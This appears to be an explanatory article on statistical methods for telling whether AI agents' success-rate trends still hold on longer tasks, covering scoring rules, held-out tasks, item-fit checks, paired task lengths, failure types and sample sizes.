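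The team needs to grade the predictions with a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. If the true success rate is 20%, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, while a forecast of 20% averages 0.16. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the forecast's 0.30 error.

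Nguyen and Fithian also use scores tied to a particular threshold. For a manager who needs 80% reliability, a forecast above 80% gets a penalty of 0.8 points if the run fails, and a forecast below 80% gets a penalty of 0.2 if the run succeeds. The Brier score is twice the average of these penalties over all thresholds, so a curve can have the better Brier score and still be worse at the threshold the manager needs.

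Using several cut-offs helps to distinguish a curve with the wrong shape from a real break in the trend. The next table gives made-up errors, in percentage points, for one team with each problem. The real break is at two hours.

| Longest tasks in the fit | Wrong shape: error at 1 hour | Wrong shape: error at 2 hours | Break: error at 1 hour | Break: error at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
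| 30 minutes | 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 hour | – | 3 | – | 15 |

If the fitted curve has the wrong shape, the error grows as the team predicts further ahead, from 3 points at one doubling to 8 at two and 15 at three. The team should therefore allow for an error of at least 15 points at sixteen hours. If the trend breaks, the error appears at two hours wherever the fit stops. Real data will be less tidy, partly because doubling the human time doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty.

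Forecasters have used the same check on trends across models. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI hid the results of models trained with the most computing power and predicted them from the rest. Predictions of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by an average of 6 percentage points, and the error grew for larger increases. Steep improvements were hard to predict from weak models alone.

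Leaving out random tasks or task families, as METR did when it compared curves, tests only whether the curve works for new tasks of familiar difficulty. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, predicted models' scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, after seeing each model answer only 16 questions. They call this extrapolation, but they chose the unseen tasks at random. A curve could pass this test and still fail on tasks harder than any in the collection.

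Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, tested a case closer to the manager's problem. They split each of ten multiple-choice benchmarks into an easier and a harder set, estimated models' abilities from the easier set alone, and predicted their results on the harder one. The predictions generally followed the real results closely, which is good evidence for a shared difficulty scale. But they had already estimated the harder questions' difficulty from other models' answers, so the method can't be used on tasks that no model has attempted.

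Hiding the hardest tasks also uses up the scarcest data. If the team tries different curves until one predicts the hidden results, those results have become part of the fit, and the team needs new hard tasks for an independent test.

### Find where rival curves part

The team can fit several plausible curves to all its results and record the task length at which the curves' predictions start to differ enough to matter. In the running example, curves A and B differ by 1.5 percentage points at four hours, 4.5 at eight and 7 at sixteen. If the manager can tolerate a five-point difference between them, the predictions stop being usable soon after eight hours.

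This check takes almost no effort, and it shows which task lengths would be most informative. For an 80% chance of rejecting whichever of Curves A and B is wrong, with a 5% chance of rejecting the right one, the team needs about 550 independent eight-hour tasks, but only about 145 sixteen-hour tasks or 70 forty-hour tasks. Longer tasks cost more to build, so tasks of around twenty hours are probably the best value.

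Agreement between the curves is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because the true curve may not be among them.

### Look for tasks that are out of order

A curve can predict the right average success rate and still be systematically wrong, so the team should compare predicted and actual success within each band of difficulty. If the model does better than predicted on 15-minute tasks and worse on two-hour ones, the curve is too shallow, and its predictions for longer tasks are probably too high.

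Next, the team can look at individual tasks. Psychologists use person-fit statistics to find test-takers whose pattern of right and wrong answers is surprising given their overall ability. *TopicResponse* (2016) explains one of these statistics, called outfit, which is sensitive to lucky guesses and careless mistakes. It averages the squared surprise of each result:

surprise² = (result − p)² / (p(1 − p))

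Here p is the predicted chance of success. The average should be around 1 if the predictions are right. A failure contributes 49 on a task with p = 98% and 1 on a task with p = 50%.

Suppose two models attempt six tasks with predicted success rates of 95%, 85%, 65%, 35%, 15% and 5%, and each solves three. The first solves the three easiest and has an outfit of about 0.3. The second solves the two easiest and the hardest, and has an outfit of 3.6. The second model may have seen the hardest task in training or found a shortcut, so solving it is weak evidence that the model will solve other hard tasks.

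Six tasks are too few to prove anything, and the usual cut-offs can mislead. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) discusses another popular person-fit statistic, which many users had compared with a standard bell curve. That comparison is wrong when the test-taker's ability is estimated, as it nearly always is. It is safer to simulate many sets of results from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each set, and count how often chance alone produces a pattern as odd as the real one.

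Differential item functioning means that a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested for it by comparing language models' results in English and other languages. After adjusting for overall differences between the languages, an average of 48.3% of the questions tested from a set of math problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 31.8% of those from MMLU, a broad exam. A difficulty scale can therefore fail for many individual tasks after a change, such as translation, that keeps their content the same.

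An evaluator can run the same test with the team's model as one group and all other models as the second. Tasks that are unexpectedly hard for the team's model may share a feature, such as a need to remember early decisions, that is more common in long jobs.

The questions a model fails may also share only a trivial feature, such as the position of the correct answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions. Two versions of a small Mistral model differed by only 17 correct answers overall and by four on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. Yet one did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Someone who saw only which questions each model failed might have concluded that the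 two models understood different kinds of humor.

Faulty tasks can also make a trend appear to break. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) compares how hard tasks turned out to be with how hard a statistical model predicted they would be from their descriptions. One software task was far harder than predicted, with a 9% success rate, and an earlier OpenAI audit had found that its instructions lacked necessary information. Another was easier than predicted, and the audit had discussed it as a case of models having seen the answer in training. Two examples don't establish how reliable the method is, but they are a reason to read the tasks with surprising results before drawing conclusions about the model being tested.

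None of these item checks can detect a break that affects every model equally. If all models fail a task, an item response theory analysis rates the task as hard and flags none of the models as unusual.

### Build the same task at two lengths

The team can build short and long versions of the same task to separate the effect of length from other differences between tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) do this for the HORIZON benchmark in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* by either inserting extra steps that even a perfect agent would need or combining several independent tasks into one. They measure length by the smallest number of actions that would complete the task, so repeating a failed action 50 times doesn't make a short task count as long.

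A lower success rate on the long version isn't a break by itself, because more steps mean more chances to fail. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose testing the agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct version of the earlier work, and multiplying the success rates. If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of attempts. If it actually completes 10%, something about doing the repairs in sequence makes them harder. Peng and colleagues call the logarithm of this ratio the horizon residual:

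ln(expected success / observed success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41

A residual near zero means the short stages predict the long task well. A negative residual means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it goes back and fixes its mistakes.

The residual can be imprecise even with many runs. For independent runs, its variance is roughly the sum of (1 − p)/(np) over the four stages and the full task, where p is each success rate and n is the number of runs. With 50 runs of each, the four stages together contribute 0.02 and the full task contributes 0.18, so the 95% interval for the ratio of expected to observed success runs from about 1.7 to 10. Most of the uncertainty comes from the full task, which succeeded only about five times, so extra runs are most useful there.

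Peng and colleagues' ChainSWE benchmark, which links 304 bugs into 100 chains, shows a gap of this kind in real software work. Agents fixed an average of 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs the same agents could fix from correct code, so testing each bug separately would have missed those failures.

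The comparison depends on how the team divides up the task. A correct starting point can reveal what the next stage is, which makes that stage easier than in a real job. Separate stages may also get more total time than a full run. Peng and colleagues warn that two reasonable ways of setting the starting points could give residuals with opposite signs, and they recommend drawing a conclusion only if it holds for every reasonable way.

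Paired versions are designed to keep the individual steps equally hard, so they also can't show whether real two-day jobs contain harder steps than two-hour ones.

### Track partial progress and kinds of failure

Grading intermediate stages can show changes in progress on tasks where complete success is too rare to measure. A job that fails in its first ten minutes and one that fails just before the end both count as failures in the success rate. A model that used to finish six of eight stages and now finishes three has got worse, even if it completes the whole job 2% of the time in both cases.

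Classifying failures can reveal a break even earlier. For example, the team could sort failed runs into ordinary coding mistakes and cases where the agent forgot an instruction.

| Human time for the task | Ordinary mistakes | Forgotten instructions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 23% | 2% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 32% | 18% | 50% |

The success rates match Curve A, which predicts 36.5% success at four hours. But failures from forgotten instructions triple each time task length doubles, while failures from ordinary mistakes are leveling off. If both trends continue, forgotten instructions will cause 54% of four-hour runs to fail, and success will fall to 14%. This forecast is also an extrapolation, and the tripling can't continue for long, but it gives the team a specific reason to test four-hour tasks before trusting Curve A.

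In more than 3,100 runs of web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the mix of failures changed as tasks got longer, with planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, becoming dominant. They used a language model to classify the failures and compared its labels with a human's on 40 runs. Agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 between human annotators. This is encouraging, but 40 runs spread over seven categories leave only a few examples of each.

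A new kind of failure is easy to miss while it is rare. If it occurs in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 50 runs will contain none. Seeing that the failures have changed also doesn't establish why. Peng and colleagues cite a benchmark of very long software projects in which agents compressed their own history partway through 71 runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused the failures, or agents may have needed it mostly in runs that were already going badly.

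Grading errors can create a false break or hide a real one. In an audit that Peng and colleagues cite, an AI judge disagreed with hand-written checks on 1.4% of runs and with tests taken from existing software projects on 32.4%. If the team grades its short tasks with hand-written checks and its long tasks with existing project tests, success may appear to drop only because the grading method changed.

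### Signals available before grading

The checks described so far require graded results, which the team doesn't have for the manager's real two-day jobs. Some signals available earlier may show that a job is unlike the ones the team has tested, but they can't replace graded results.

One check is to reword the question and see whether the model's answer changes. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models seven versions of each competition math problem, including a translation, a dialogue and a table of the answer options, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers agreed. Qwen3-8B answered one original problem correctly, but across the seven versions it chose the correct option, E, twice, chose A three times and gave no usable answer twice, so only four pairs agreed. Three quarters of the models used to measure difficulty had failed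 that problem.

Across two sets of problems, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.56 with the share of other models that failed (1 would mean both ranked the problems identically). Among problems the model had answered correctly, the correlation was still 0.42 on one set and 0.55 on the other. Inconsistency can therefore give an early warning by rising while the success rate is still perfect. The length of the model's solution worked about as well and doesn't require seven extra runs. Both signals would be harder to use on a two-day programming job, where two different programs can both be right.

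The team can also ask the model to rate its own attempts. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence, effort, ability and other qualities from 1 to 10. The confidence ratings were too optimistic. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated failures from successes better, including on the hard tasks. These ratings came after the attempts, whereas those in Akimitsu's exam came before and predicted success only weakly.

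A team with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may be able to predict whether the model will succeed before it starts answering. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes to predict success from the activations just before the model began its answer. They measured how often the probes ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 50%.

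The probes became less accurate as the model became more capable. When GPT-OSS-20B used more reasoning on math problems, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the standard probe's score fell from 78% to 64%. A more flexible probe reached 76% at the highest level of reasoning, so some of the information was still present but harder to extract. On another set of problems, probes predicted what human students found hard much better than what the model would get wrong. A team that trains a probe on short tasks and applies it to long ones could easily end up measuring difficulty for humans rather than for the model.

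The easiest signal to get is the task description. Krsteski and Meyer used 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks to predict difficulty from features such as the length of the description and how uncertain small language models were about a written analysis of the task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was about 0.40 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmark, but only 0.23 on benchmarks the predictor hadn't seen. The manager's jobs are more like the unseen benchmarks, and a correlation of 0.23 is useful for choosing which jobs to test first but far too weak for deciding which ones to trust the model with.

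Krsteski and Meyer also show that a popular score can make such predictors look much better than they are. It is the same score used for the probes, but calculated over attempts by many different agents. A predictor that assigns every task the same difficulty still scores 71.5%, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Anyone evaluating an early-warning signal should therefore check how well it ranks tasks for a single agent.

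The team learns how all these signals relate to success from tasks it can grade, and that relation may change on harder ones. A jump in inconsistency on two-day jobs is a good reason to test further, but low inconsistency doesn't show that the answers are right.

### How many hard tasks are enough?

Suppose the curve predicts 50% success on a new band of hard tasks, but the true rate is 20%. The team runs each task once and flags a break if there are too few successes. With five independent tasks, it can flag a break only if all five fail, because getting one success or fewer would be too common even if the curve were right. If the curve is right, all five fail with probability 0.5⁵, or 3%. If the true rate is 20%, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the team would miss this large break about two times out of three.

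Suppose the success rate on harder tasks drops from the predicted 50% to 20%. A team that tests twenty independent tasks and flags a break at five or fewer successes would detect this drop 80% of the time. If the rate were still 50%, the team would flag a break by mistake 2% of the time. METR's January 2026 suite had only five tasks of 16 hours or longer, so even a drop this large at that length would probably have gone unnoticed in those tasks alone.

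Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks from one family tend to succeed or fail together, which reduces the effective number:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Twenty tasks in five families of four, with a correlation of 0.5, give about as much information as eight independent tasks. If tasks in the same family always have the same result, the twenty tasks give as much information as five independent ones.

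| Hard tasks | Raise the alarm at | False alarms | Breaks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 independent tasks | 0 successes | 3% | 33% |
| 20 independent tasks | 5 or fewer | 2% | 80% |
| 20 tasks in five families, correlation 0.5 | 3 or fewer | 3% | 47% |
| 20 tasks in five families, results always the same | 0 successes | 3% | 33% |

A team that ignores the families and keeps the cut-off of five successes will get false alarms 11% of the time in the third row and 19% in the fourth. Rerunning the same tasks adds little power for the same reason, so the money is better spent on new families.

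Detecting a smaller break takes many more tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 35%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the team needs nearly 70 independent tasks. Breaks are also hard to detect where the curve predicts little success. The curve predicts 16% success on sixteen-hour jobs, so even if it were right, five failures in a row would happen 42% of the time. The team would need 18 straight failures to reject the prediction at the 5% level. A break is easier to detect at a length where the curve predicts moderate success, such as four hours.

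Running more checks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If five independent checks each have a 3% false-alarm rate, there is a 14% chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. The team can respond to a first alarm by building more tasks of the kind that triggered it, and abandon the curve only if the new results show the same problem.

### Breaks beyond the hardest task

Suppose a model can process only a limited amount of text and runs out of room on tasks longer than ten hours. A check that uses only tasks of up to eight hours is no more likely to raise an alarm for this model than for one without the limit. So when a break affects only tasks harder than any tested, the probability of detecting it equals the check's false-alarm rate.

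Testing the model on harder tasks, raising the difficulty in steps, can reveal that the trend is breaking. This is easier with a suite that has many tasks beyond the model's current ability. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 computer-security tasks, and the strongest agent tested would solve an estimated 66 of them less than half the time.

When the team has no harder tasks to test, information other than success rates can sometimes show that a trend may break. For example, the team might record how much text the model processes and find that two-hour tasks fill a fifth of its context window and that the amount grows in proportion to task length. The team could then expect problems at around ten hours, when the window would be full, even if it had never seen a task fail for that reason.
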